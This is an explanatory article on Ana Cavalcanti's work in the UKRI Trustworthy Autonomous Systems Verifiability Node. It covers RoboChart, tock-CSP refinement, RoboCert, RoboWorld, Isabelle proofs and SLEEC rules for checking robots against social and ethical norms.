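# Ana Cavalcanti's role in the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Verifiability Node

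## What was the Verifiability Node, and what was Cavalcanti's part in it?

The Verifiability Node was a £3 million British research project on how to check that autonomous systems behave as they should. An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them with little or no human control, such as a driverless train or a drone that plans its own route. The project began in November 2020 under Mohammad Mousavi, a professor of software engineering. Ana Cavalcanti, a computer scientist at the University of York, led York's part with her colleague Jim Woodcock.

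The Royal Academy of Engineering, in *Professor Ana Cavalcanti*, lists her as one of its Chairs in Emerging Technologies and the leader of RoboStar, a research centre for the software engineering of robots. RoboStar's members build languages for modelling robot software, such as RoboChart, and tools to simulate and test the models and prove properties of them. Cavalcanti's work in the node extended this research, which had begun before the node was funded.

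### The programme and its nodes

The node was part of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, a £33 million programme of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder of research. One of UKRI's councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the programme. In *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, UKRI justified the programme by arguing that society will benefit from autonomous systems only if people trust them, so the systems have to work reliably and suit the legal, ethical and social setting in which they operate.

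A "node" was a large project on one aspect of that problem. UKRI announced six: Verifiability (then based at the University of Leicester), Functionality (Shane Windsor, Bristol), Governance and Regulation (Subramanian Ramamoorthy, Edinburgh), Resilience (Radu Calinescu, York), Trust (Helen Hastie, Heriot-Watt) and Security (Neeraj Suri, Lancaster). The University of Southampton led the Hub that coordinated them, with Gopal Ramchurn in charge and teams at Nottingham and King's College London.

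Some accounts list seven nodes, including the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation*, which adds responsibility. UKRI (2021) opened a separate £3 million call for that strand later, in February 2021. It offered awards of £400,000 to £700,000, so the money was meant for several smaller projects.

The Verifiability Node's grant, EP/V026801, was for 42 months, according to Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability*. Counting from November 2020, it was due to end in April 2024, but it may have been extended, as the sister project on security seems to have been. Cranfield University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* dates that project from 1 November 2020 to 30 April 2024, also 42 months, while Lancaster University's *TAS-S Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node* gives its end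 as 31 October 2024. The Hub finished on 31 August 2024, according to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*. In November 2026 RoboStar still listed the Verifiability and Resilience Nodes among its "ongoing" projects, but that entry looks out of date.

The member universities also changed. RoboStar listed five at the time of the award. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), which set out the project's agenda in the magazine *Computer*, had eleven authors from six universities: King's College London, York, Manchester, Sheffield, Leeds and Durham. Leicester was no longer included. Mousavi joined King's in 2021 (King's College London, *Professor Mohammad Reza Mousavi*), and the ending of the grant number changed from /1 to /2, which is consistent with the grant moving with him.

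### Two York efforts that are easy to confuse

Cavalcanti worked in both Mousavi's Verifiability Node and Calinescu's Resilience Node, which were separate projects. They are easy to confuse because both began in November 2020 with about £3 million and five universities, and in both Cavalcanti's job was to design notations, which are languages or diagrams with exact rules for what each symbol means.

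RoboStar's *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* describes Cavalcanti's task in the Verifiability Node as defining and formalising notations so that engineers could check many kinds of property with many kinds of proof and test. This mostly meant describing robots and connecting the different checks made on them. Woodcock shared the work in York, and Rob Hierons led the Sheffield team. In the Resilience Node, Cavalcanti's task was to find usable, formal notations for resilience requirements, which set out what people demand of the robots.

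The Resilience Node also had a wider spread of disciplines, with law, philosophy and psychology alongside computer science and engineering. The University of York, in *£3M awarded to interdisciplinary project to improve socio-technical resilience and trustworthiness* (2020), announced a team of 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers to build systems that cope with unexpected situations and respect "social, legal, ethical, empathy and cultural norms and rules". Much of the later York work on turning such norms into checkable rules came from this node, not the Verifiability Node, even though Cavalcanti's name is on it. The two nodes did collaborate, for example on how to describe uncertainty in models, and the programme's own publications did not strictly separate people by node. RoboStar's *Professors Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock on TAS Thought Pieces* (2023) reported that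 the programme's essay on resilience cited Cavalcanti and its essay on verification cited Woodcock.

Sources differ on Cavalcanti's formal title within the Verifiability Node. UKRI named Mousavi alone as leader. The University of York, in *Trustworthy Autonomous System*, names Mousavi, Cavalcanti and Woodcock as the project's leaders. A mirror copy of the TAS Verifiability Node website has the most detailed list: Mousavi as principal investigator, Cavalcanti and Michael Fisher of Manchester as deputies, and Woodcock as York's site leader. The deputy title is plausible, and it would explain why York's page lists her beside Mousavi. But neither York nor RoboStar uses it in describing the project, so it has weaker support than the fact that she and Woodcock led the work in York.

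### Ways of checking a robot

One of the node's shared test cases was a firefighting drone. Its designers might want it to head home whenever its battery falls below a fifth of its charge. They can check this in several ways, but each method misses different kinds of error.

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system has a stated property. For the drone, an engineer would write its decision rules as an exact model and show that the modelled drone never flies onward with a low battery. The method is appealing because the analysis covers every case the model allows.

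Model checking is the automatic form of this. In *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon (2020) describes how the engineer gives the tool a model and a property, and the tool either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks it. For the drone, a counterexample might be that a battery warning arrives while the pump is running and the controller ignores it. An exhaustive search needs a finite model, and the number of possible states grows fast as variables are added. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and thirty have more than a billion.

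Theorem proving replaces the search with a proof that a computer checks step by step. It could establish the drone's property for infinitely many cases at once, covering every battery capacity and every length of flight. People usually have to guide the proof, which takes skill and time.

Testing means running the software on chosen cases, in a simulator or on the real machine. For example, the team might fly the drone into fifty staged fires and check whether it returns from each one. A flight test includes effects that a model may leave out, such as worn motors and smoke on the sensors, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone will return from a fire that wasn't tested.

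The last technique, runtime verification, leaves part of the checking until the system is in use. A monitor program compares what the drone does with what it should do and raises an alarm when they differ. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher calls it "far too popular" to build a system, let it act without restriction and rely on the monitor to flag anything bad.

### Reliability and beneficiality

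Mousavi and colleagues begin the *Computer* article by discussing trust. They write that the trustworthiness of an ordinary machine often depends mainly on its reliability. People trust brakes, for example, because they work. When a machine makes its own decisions, trust also depends on whether those decisions are for the user's benefit. They call this "beneficiality", a term from earlier work that Fisher co-wrote, and it concerns why a system does something as well as what it does. They give the example of the killer robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*. Anyone it is hunting would prefer it to be unreliable, and its reliability becomes desirable only once its purpose is known to be good.

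The distinction is useful, but it does not settle whose benefit counts. The article refers to decisions for "our" benefit and defines trust by the user's goals. Its real-world example is a system that covertly pollutes more than the law allows. A car like that may serve its driver well while harming the people who breathe its exhaust, so beneficiality cannot just mean serving the user. Somebody has to state whose interests matter and how they rank before there is a property to verify, and even then a proof can show only that a robot obeys the rule, not that the rule is a good one.

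Another problem is finding out why a machine acted. This is manageable when a program with explicit goals and plans makes the decisions, because an engineer can read the program and a model checker can search it. A system whose decisions come straight from a neural network has no list of goals to inspect, so claims that it is beneficial are harder to verify. Fisher recommends building systems in which "symbolic" components make the decisions and "sub-symbolic" ones, such as neural networks, are used only to recognise patterns and adapt. Manchester's part of the node followed this approach, and its research group, the Autonomy and Verification Network, worked on high-level decisions about ethics and regulations.

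### Why one method was not enough

Mousavi and colleagues argue that nobody can, or should, rely on a single technique. Autonomy comes in degrees. Some systems follow decisions coded in advance, some adapt to feedback from their surroundings, and some weigh their own goals against a changing situation. A technique that suits one may be useless for another. The firefighting drone contains several of these at once. Its flight control involves continuous physics, its camera software may be trained on pictures of flames, and its mission planner may be a set of rules. The case for several methods is strong for a machine like this because its parts differ in kind, but it is weaker as a general principle. Each extra method adds a model that someone must keep consistent with the others, and several checks add little if they all share the same false assumption, for example about the wind.

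The node divided its work into three areas, which Mousavi and colleagues split into eight work packages. The foundational area covered models and concepts, a unifying framework, and ways of composing models. The second area developed verification techniques for software and physical control, for learning components, and for symbolic AI, including its intentions, policies and ethics. The third, "bridging the gap", dealt with the difference between models and reality, with one package on physical platforms and another on users. All three areas shared case studies, including the drone and a robot arm that helps people dress, where a mistake would pull on the person's shoulder. York's task of defining and formalising notations falls mainly in the foundational area.

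The node's long-range goal was a "verified autonomy store", similar to a phone's app store. Its vision statement described a UK repository in about ten years. A developer would submit a component, such as an obstacle-avoidance routine, and the store would verify it extensively. Buyers would get the software along with its design models, models of the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it satisfies and the evidence for them. When the developer changed the component, the store would automatically verify it again.

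The models of platforms and environments would make such a store worth having. A routine that avoids obstacles when its sensor reports ten times a second may fail on a cheaper robot whose sensor reports twice a second, and a certificate of correctness alone would not show this. Reuse could also cut costs, since each new project would not have to verify the same part from scratch. But the store was an aspiration. Mousavi and colleagues promised foundational research "to enable the possibility" of one, and the progress they reported in 2023 consisted of languages, theories, monitoring algorithms and case studies, with no working store.

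### What it takes to combine results

Both a store of separately verified parts and a verification effort that uses many methods depend on being able to combine results. In the drone example, a model checker shows that the controller orders a retreat whenever the temperature reading passes a limit. A theorem prover shows that the drone gets clear within three seconds of the order. Flight tests suggest that the sensor is accurate. These results do not by themselves establish that the drone never overheats.

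Several conditions must hold first. "Retreat" has to mean the same event in the controller's model and in the model of the motors. Both models have to represent time consistently, though a simple controller model may leave it out. If the proof about the motors assumes light wind, something else has to guarantee that, or the conclusion has to include that assumption. The flight software has to faithfully implement the model that passed the check.

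The node used a shared mathematical foundation called Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which Tony Hoare and He Jifeng set out in a 1998 book. Cavalcanti and Woodcock had worked on it for years and wrote a tutorial on it in 2004. UTP treats programs, models and requirements alike as logical statements about what someone could observe. Let *b* be the drone's battery charge before a manoeuvre and *b′* the charge afterwards. A manoeuvre that uses exactly 5 units is the statement *b′ = b − 5*. A requirement that no manoeuvre may use more than 10 is *b′ ≥ b − 10*. The first statement implies the second for every value of *b*, so the manoeuvre meets the requirement. This relation is called refinement, and it means that the requirement allows every behaviour of the more detailed description.

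Assumptions fit into the same scheme. The 2004 tutorial is about "designs", statements that pair a precondition *P* with a result *Q*. Two extra observations record whether the program has started (*ok*) and whether it has finished (*ok′*), and the design then reads

(*ok* and *P*) implies (*ok′* and *Q*).

If the program starts when *P* is true, it finishes and makes *Q* true, but the design guarantees nothing about the result if *P* is false. Writing "the wind is light" as *P* makes the condition on the motor proof explicit.

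Other kinds of model need other observations. A timed model adds a clock, *t* before and *t′* after, and a rule that *t′* is never smaller than *t*, so that time cannot run backwards. UTP calls such rules healthiness conditions. Theories with different observations can then be linked. Let *M* be a timed model of the drone, and let *U* be the same model with the events and the battery but without the clock. *U* allows everything *M* allows, so *M* implies *U*. If a model checker shows that *U* implies some safety requirement *S* that does not mention time, then *M* implies *S* as well, so the untimed result, which is easier to obtain, also holds for the timed model. But checking *U* cannot show that the drone gets clear in three seconds, because *U* has no clock.

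This deals with much of the problem of shared meaning, at least for models that people can write as logical statements. The node also implemented the theory in Isabelle/UTP, which is built on the proof assistant Isabelle, so that a computer checks the links between theories. Mousavi and colleagues reported that this work was under way. The precise meanings of the newest notations were still being worked out, and adding them to Isabelle/UTP was among the next steps.

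Test results fit less easily, because fifty good flights do not show that every flight will be good, even when the results are translated into logic. RoboStar's separate RoboTest project addressed part of this problem by generating tests that are certain to find any fault of a specified class. Passing them all shows that the system has no faults, provided that any faults it could have belong to that class. Connecting the model to the machine is harder still. UTP can relate one description of the drone to another, but checking whether any of them matches the actual drone in the smoke requires empirical evidence, and the node left that to the work packages on physical platforms and users.

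## How do the York notations let engineers check a robot's software?

Engineers who use the York tools first draw the robot's control software as a diagram in RoboChart. A program called RoboTool translates the diagram into a mathematical model. The engineers then state a property the model should have, and a checker called FDR either confirms it or returns a counterexample.

Most of this chain is older than the Verifiability Node. RoboStar began with RoboCalc, an earlier EPSRC project in which Cavalcanti, Woodcock and Jon Timmis set out to build one framework for modelling, simulating and programming robots. RoboChart and its link to FDR come from that project. The node helped fund new languages that let engineers state properties and describe a robot's surroundings, and later a proof method that handles models too large for FDR.

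### From a diagram to a mathematical model

A RoboChart model starts with a block for the robotic platform, which lists what the hardware offers the software: events such as an obstacle warning, operations such as "move", and variables such as the current speed. The software consists of controllers, each containing one or more state machines that run in parallel. Because the software refers to the hardware only through the platform's list, engineers can reuse the design on another robot that offers everything on that list.

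In *RoboCert*, Windsor and Cavalcanti (2022) use the example of a foraging robot that collects items and stores them in a nest. One of its state machines, Avoid, waits for an obstacle event. When the event occurs, the machine resets a clock, commands a turn and enters the Turning state. A guard, which is a condition on a transition, keeps it there until enough time has passed since the reset. The machine then stops the turn and goes back to waiting.

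RoboTool translates such a diagram into CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language that describes a system as processes interacting through instantaneous events. Plain CSP records only the order of events. RoboChart's timed translation uses a dialect called tock-CSP, in which an event named tock marks the passing of one unit of time, whose length engineers choose. All the parallel processes have to perform tock together, so they share a single clock.

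An engineer can check some properties, such as freedom from deadlock, by writing one line of near-English. A machine is deadlocked when it can do nothing more. Properties particular to one robot usually need a specification to compare the model with.

### A refinement check, worked by hand

The following small example is an illustration, not taken from a real robot. A specification *S* demands that the robot stop within one time unit of meeting an obstacle. In tock-CSP this is

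*S* = obstacle → ((stop → Skip) ▶ 1) ; *S*

The arrow means "and then", Skip means "finish", and ▶ 1 allows at most one tock before the bracketed part finishes. After the semicolon, *S* starts again. The controller *C* waits for two time units and then stops at once:

*C* = obstacle → Wait 2 ; ((stop → Skip) ▶ 0) ; *C*

A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform from its start, and traces(*C*) is the set of all the traces of *C*. The controller refines the specification when

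traces(*C*) ⊆ traces(*S*),

so that everything the controller can do is something the specification allows. Here *S* allows (obstacle, stop) and (obstacle, tock, stop). *C* can perform (obstacle, tock, tock, stop), which is not a trace of *S*, so refinement fails and this trace is the counterexample. The fault is in fact present by the second tock, since *S* does not let time pass again until the robot has stopped. If the designers shorten the wait to one unit, *C* produces (obstacle, tock, stop) and the check succeeds.

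FDR does this comparison automatically by exploring the states of both processes. But comparing traces can only rule out bad behaviour. A controller that ignored its obstacle sensor would perform only tocks, and it would pass because *S* allows any number of tocks before an obstacle.

Richer versions of refinement close this loophole by also recording refusals, which are sets of events that a process will not accept at a given moment. *Testing using CSP models* (Baxter, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines refinement in tock-CSP this way. Refinement still means that one set contains another, but the sets now hold sequences of events and refusals. The controller that ignores obstacles then fails the check, because it refuses an event that *S* is ready to accept.

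### RoboCert: stating the property

Few roboticists could write *S* without training. Windsor and Cavalcanti describe RoboChart's original language for properties as a thin layer over the underlying mathematics, and say that only experts in that mathematics could use the language fully. Their replacement, RoboCert, adapts the sequence diagrams of the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams in software engineering. In these diagrams, vertical lines stand for components, arrows between them for messages, and time runs down the page.

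One diagram describes a turn by the foraging robot. An obstacle event occurs, the software immediately commands a turn, one time unit passes, and the software immediately commands a stop. The diagram's assertion is that this sequence is "not observed", meaning that the robot never completes a turn so quickly. RoboTool translates the diagram into tock-CSP and passes it to FDR with the translated model. FDR needs a value for every constant, so the example sets the turning speed and radius to 2. The result could differ for other values.

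The same kind of diagram can show everything the robot may do or give an example of something it should be able to do. In the first case, the refinement check requires the diagram to include all the model's behaviours. In the second, the check is reversed, so the model must include all the diagram's behaviours.

RoboCert also adds features that UML lacks. An "until" box allows any messages from a chosen set until a particular event happens, so an engineer can constrain the response to an obstacle without describing everything else the robot does. Marking a message as "hot" requires the software to be ready for it at any time. A hot obstacle message would rule out software that reads its sensor only after a delay.

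The node can reasonably be credited with RoboCert. The 2022 paper acknowledges the node's grant alongside three others, including those for RoboCalc and RoboTest, and when Windsor and Cavalcanti exhibited the language in York that October, the catalogue record listed only the node's grant. It is less clear how much easier RoboCert makes an engineer's work. The paper demonstrates it on one small example and leaves larger case studies and usability trials with robotics experts for later. The published diagrams were also drawn by hand, because the tool accepted only a text version. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), which uses RoboChart's assertion language, notes that complex refinement properties still require blocks of CSP and knowledge of how the translation names things.

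Some requirements concern how likely an outcome is, and a sequence diagram cannot express them. In *RoboCertProb*, Ye and Woodcock (2024) developed a separate language for these, written in controlled English, a restricted form with exact rules. Their teaching example is a robot that flips a coin before each step along a line and gets stuck if it takes too many steps without returning to its starting point. An engineer can specify the coin's bias and use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate how likely the robot is to get stuck. Ye and Woodcock applied the language to the controllers of two real robots, one that paints in a factory and one that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

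### RoboWorld: stating what the surroundings must be like

A property may be true only in suitable surroundings. For example, a robot that starts too close to an obstacle cannot avoid it in time, however good its software is. Roboticists usually have such limits in mind but rarely write them down. Cavalcanti, Baxter and Carvalho (2021) introduced RoboWorld, a controlled English for recording them. Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues fully defined the language in a 2023 article, which lists the Verifiability Node among its funders.

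A RoboWorld document has one part for assumptions and one for mappings. The assumptions describe the robot, the area where it works and other things in that area. An example from Carvalho's *Roboworld* is "The distance from the nest to the source is greater than 1 m." The mappings connect these descriptions to the platform's events and operations, for example by defining how close an object must be before the obstacle event occurs.

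RoboTool translates the document into a process that can include continuous quantities such as position and speed. This process runs in parallel with the software's process and synchronises with it on the platform's events and on tock. The combined model allows every environment that satisfies the assumptions, so a proof about it covers all of them, whereas a simulation covers one scenario at a time.

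Engineers also need the assumptions for testing. Without them, a test generator may produce situations the robot was never meant to handle, and engineers learn little from failures in those tests.

RoboWorld assumes there is no wind or rain unless the document mentions them, so an engineer who forgets the wind will get a proof that may not hold in it. The language lets other people see and challenge the assumptions, but someone still has to check whether they are true where the robot will work.

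### Generating tests from the same model

Sometimes engineers have no access to a robot's source code and can only test the robot from outside. CSP needs adjusting for this because it treats every event as something both sides agree to, while in a test the tester controls the inputs and the robot controls the outputs. In *Inputs and outputs in CSP*, Cavalcanti, Hierons and Nogueira (2020) developed a theory of testing that distinguishes inputs from outputs but does not include time. The 2023 theory by Baxter, Cavalcanti, Maciej Gazda and Hierons adds time.

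Each test in this theory comes from a behaviour that the specification forbids. Baxter and colleagues give the example of a simple rescue drone that must wait one time unit after take-off, then move, and only then respond to a signal that it has found its target. The forbidden sequence is (takeoff, tock, found), where "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. The tester watches for take-off and lets a time unit pass. If the drone does anything else during that unit, the test ends as inconclusive. If not, the tester offers the "found" signal. The drone fails if it accepts the signal without having moved, and passes otherwise.

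The paper proves that the full set of such tests is exhaustive, meaning that a system violates the specification if and only if it fails at least one of them. It also proves that ordinary refinement in tock-CSP implies the version used for testing. A system that developers have correctly shown to refine its specification will therefore pass, and a failed test points to a real mistake in development.

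In the theory, time cannot pass while the system has an output ready. So if a drone has one time unit to land in the specification, the testing version requires it to land immediately, unless the designer has written the delay into the model as an explicit wait.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the real system behaves like some model in tock-CSP, even though nobody knows which one. If the system can respond in several ways to the same test, the tester must repeat the test often enough to see all of them, and the theory does not specify how many repetitions are enough. The exhaustive set may also be infinite, and the authors leave the choice of a finite part of it to future work. A team that runs a thousand of these tests has a well-founded selection, but the guarantee requires the whole set.

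This theory is harder to credit to the node than RoboCert or RoboWorld. The theory fits the node's aim of combining different kinds of evidence, and Hierons led the node's Sheffield team. But it extends the 2020 theory, and Cavalcanti and Hierons were also leading RoboTest, which had its own grants for testing research.

### When a model is too large for the checker

FDR is a model checker, so the growth in the number of states limits it too. Ye, Foster and Woodcock (2023), in *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees*, cite a capacity of about 10¹² states after compression, or roughly 10²⁰ before it, for a version of FDR that runs on a computer cluster. But a single variable that can take any real number gives a model infinitely many states. Yan, Foster and Habli (2023), in *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*, conclude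 that for this reason model checking of RoboChart does not scale.

York uses theorem proving in Isabelle to check models of a robot's software. Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version, which the node's grant helped to fund, in *Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL*. Their method can prove that a state machine is free of deadlock even when other parts of the robot can change variables that the machine uses.

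The method relies on an invariant, a condition on the variables that always has to hold. In the authors' teaching example, a robot moves along a line towards a destination. The variable *obs* is 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there is none, *pos* is the robot's position, and *dest* is the destination. The invariant is

*obs* ∈ {−1, 1} and *pos* ≤ *dest*.

The proof that the machine never gets stuck has to show that, in every state except a final one, some transition is available whenever the invariant holds, and that taking the transition keeps the invariant true. In the state Detect, one transition requires *obs* = 1 and the other requires *obs* = −1, so exactly one of them is available. In the state Move, the robot announces its arrival if *pos* = *dest*. Otherwise *pos* is less than *dest*, and since both are whole numbers, adding 1 to *pos* cannot take it past *dest*.

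This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof assumes that the rest of the system respects the invariant and guarantees that the machine's own actions do. Without the invariant, the proof failed, and the tool found a case where *obs* was 3 and neither transition out of Detect was available.

One of their case studies is an industrial underwater vehicle that maintains equipment on the seabed. An industrial partner had designed a safety component that switches the vehicle between operator control, normal automatic operation, a slower high-caution mode and emergency collision avoidance. Its state machine has only 5 states and 18 transitions, but it uses real-valued variables. FDR ran out of memory, and the model was still too large when the researchers replaced the real numbers with five integers. Isabelle proved that the transitions were free of deadlock in about 4 seconds on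 a laptop, averaged over ten runs.

The method also found a fault in a machine that plans rotations for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The machine has 9 states and 13 transitions. The proof failed, and the tool produced a counterexample in which no transition was available when the minimum rotation was −1 and the maximum was 0. After the authors corrected the conditions on the transitions, the proof succeeded. They report that FDR can be 100 times slower on the more complex models, such as this one.

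These results are good, but they cover a narrow property. A safety component that never gets stuck could still choose the wrong mode and let the vehicle hit a pipe. The method checks the transitions of one state machine at a time and assumes that the events they wait for will arrive. It does not yet handle states that contain other states, or whole controllers running in parallel. People also have to supply an invariant when the proof needs one, though the underwater vehicle's did not. FDR is still the more general tool for models small enough for it to handle, because it can check many kinds of refinement, while the new method automates the proof of one property.

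### When the model does not match the robot

A correct proof about a RoboChart model is of little use if the robot behaves differently from the model. The mistake may be in the model, and one way to find it is to step through the model by hand. Ye and colleagues built a tool that lets a user choose each event and see how the model responds, and it revealed several problems in one RoboChart model. Their project was funded separately from the node.

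Other mismatches come from the hardware. RoboSim, RoboStar's language for simulations, has one kind of model for the software and another for the robot's body and movement. A mapping connects the two, for example by relating a "move" command to the continuous motion of the wheels. In October 2025 RoboStar presented a block-diagram notation for the physical models. Its tools can generate simulations from these diagrams, and the notation also supports mathematical reasoning about the whole robot. An engineer can then check whether a robot that takes time to slow down still stops soon enough, which isn't possible with the software model alone.

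RoboTest was meant to extend the comparison to the real robot by running generated tests first in simulation and then on the robot. If a test passes in the simulator but fails on the robot, engineers know the simulation has left something out. This is probably the best available response to the problem, but it is only partial, because the physical model may have the wrong friction or sensor delay, and no set of trials covers every condition the robot will meet. The work was still under way in 2026, when Cavalcanti, Hierons, Mousavi and others wrote a new paper on models for testing robots.

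These notations offer much less for learned components, such as a neural network that recognises objects. A RoboChart model usually treats such components as part of the platform. In the firefighting drone's model, for example, the camera and its image-analysis software appear only as two events, one for a detected fire and one for no fire. FDR can check what the drone does after either event, but if the software misses a fire, the first event never occurs and the proof about the controller still holds. An engineer could include an error rate in a probabilistic model, but would have to measure it first, and it might change with the smoke or the light.

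RoboStar's clearest current project on machine learning is RoboSAPIENS, a European project led from Aarhus University on robots that adapt to unexpected changes. It includes deep-learning methods for estimating and reducing uncertainty about the robots' surroundings. York models and verifies the software architecture and the case studies, so its work mostly concerns the system around the learned parts.

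## How are social, legal and ethical norms turned into rules that can be checked?

A robot that stops in time and never gets stuck can still film a bystander without warning. Researchers at York express requirements about this kind of behaviour as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Lawyers, ethicists and psychologists help write the rules. Software then checks whether the rules contradict each other and whether a robot's design obeys them.

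### Where the rules came from

The rules came mainly from the Resilience Node. Beverley Townsend of York Law School, with Calinescu, Cavalcanti and others, introduced them in a 2022 paper on how to derive rules from broad principles. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed a precise language for writing the rules and a method of checking them in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (2025). According to that paper's acknowledgements, the Resilience Node funded the work and the Verifiability Node helped to fund Cavalcanti's part. A later overview, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026), lists the Resilience Node among its funders but not the Verifiability Node.

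The 2025 article's two examples, a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress, resemble the Verifiability Node's shared case studies. But the article traces both to published research on such machines, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the work belonged to the node.

According to the article's list of author roles, Cavalcanti helped devise the method, work out its mathematics and supervise the research. RoboStar's earlier work supplied tock-CSP, which is used to define exactly what the rules mean, and RoboChart, which is used to describe the robots' designs. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, which packages the tools as an editor and checker built on the Eclipse programming environment.

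### From a principle to a rule

Calinescu and colleagues describe a five-stage process. Developers list what a robot can sense and do, write rules with the people affected, check the rules, build the robot to follow them, and verify the result. Their example is a prototype care robot for someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. "Respect the user's autonomy" is too broad to program, so the team looks for an observable proxy, such as whether the user assents to a call for help. The robot can detect assent through speech recognition, so the team can write a rule about when it may call for help.

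The rule language has events and measures. An event happens at a moment, such as CameraStart or GoHome. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time, such as personNearby or temperature. A rule combines a triggering event, an optional condition on the measures and a response:

when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome

The drone has two seconds to warn a bystander that it is filming. If it fails, it must return to base. A rule can also forbid an event, but only for a stated period, because an unlimited ban would disable that capability for good.

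The word "unless" introduces a defeater, a condition under which the rule lapses or demands something else:

when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35

Normally the drone sounds its alarm when the camera starts. If someone is nearby, it goes home instead, because a loud alarm so close would be antisocial. Above 35°C the drone doesn't have to do either, since the heat suggests a fire, which outweighs concerns about filming a bystander. When several of these exceptions, called defeaters, apply, the last one takes priority.

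### Conflict, redundancy and conformance

The software translates each rule into a tock-CSP process. The process waits for the trigger, reads the measures before any time passes, and then restricts the robot until the rule is satisfied. To compare two rules, the software runs their processes in parallel and synchronises them on every event they share. The rules are free of conflict if, from every point the pair can reach, some event other than tock can still follow.

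Two of the drone's rules fail this test:

RuleA: when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minute

Rule3: when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes

RuleA saves the drone by requiring it to go home within 60 seconds if its battery becomes critical when there is no sign of fire. Rule3 keeps it away from any operators at its base while the alarm is sounding by forbidding it to go home for 300 seconds. Each rule is reasonable, but FDR found a sequence in which they conflict. The battery becomes critical at 20°C, so RuleA applies, and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, RuleA doesn't let any more time pass until the drone goes home, but Rule3 still forbids that, so the combined process is deadlocked.

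The drone could have avoided the conflict by leaving in the first 13 seconds. It cannot obey both rules if the alarm comes first and the battery becomes critical less than four minutes later, because RuleA's one-minute period then falls entirely within Rule3's ban. Rule3 changed during the evaluation to apply only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds. That would reduce the conflict with RuleA but not remove it, since a charged battery can still become critical two minutes later.

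Some conflicts depend on the details of the translation. Suppose the battery is critical and someone is nearby, so one rule requires the drone to go home and another requires it to sound the alarm. A person might expect the drone to do both, but if each rule also mentions the other's response in a defeater that doesn't currently apply, the translation of each rule blocks the other's response. Getir Yaman and colleagues give an example in which time can pass but neither event can happen. The conflict warning is a good reason to reread the rules, but it does not prove that a drone couldn't sensibly follow both.

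A rule is redundant if another rule already guarantees it. Rule *r₂* is redundant given *r₁* when *r₂* also allows every sequence of events that *r₁* allows. The comparison covers only the events in *r₁* and keeps the measures the same. For example, if one rule requires an alarm within two seconds, a rule that requires the same alarm after the same trigger but sets no deadline is redundant.

Conformance similarly compares a rule with a robot's design. The design conforms if, ignoring events the rule does not mention, the rule allows every sequence the design can produce for the same values of the measures. This form of refinement leaves the robot free to do other things. A RoboChart model of the drone failed to conform to the original Rule3 because it could sound its alarm near a person and then go home when its battery became critical one second later.

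### The 2025 evaluation

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the method with five experts whose fields included ethics, law, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote 13 rules for the drone and 14 for the dressing robot, which also watches for falls and controls the curtains. The researchers added four rules for the drone and seven for the robot.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
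| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after revision | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The tool compares rules two at a time, so each of the drone's 22 redundancies is a pair of rules. Most of the revised rules involved capabilities that the experts had imagined but the designs lacked, so these rules were not checked against a design.

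The experts agreed that every reported problem was real, but many were duplicates or differences in wording. The drone has few capabilities, so several experts wrote similar rules for it. The dressing robot's conflicts arose largely because experts wrote the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The researchers and experts also searched by hand for problems the tool had missed, but the article does not report what they found.

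The faults in the designs were more substantial. In its model, the drone went home whenever its battery was critical, although one rule required it to sound the alarm instead if someone was nearby and the temperature was high. The dressing robot had to call support within one minute of a fall. Another rule gave the user two minutes to agree to a new attempt after an abandoned dressing, and required the robot to call support only if that time ran out. As translated, this rule blocked any call during those two minutes, so the design could not meet both requirements if a fall and an abandoned dressing coincided.

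A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict and agreed to relax it. The tool had shown that there was a choice to make, but it could not determine whether someone who has fallen can safely wait longer. The rule as worded also does not explicitly forbid an early call, so rewriting it might have been a better solution.

Only 49 of the 210 possible pairs among the dressing robot's 21 rules had capabilities in common and needed checking. With the original deadlines, this took at most about 38 minutes on a large server. Longer deadlines made checking slower because the measures can change at each extra tock (unit of time), which multiplies the number of states. Quadrupling the deadlines raised the maximum to more than five hours, and with deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours.

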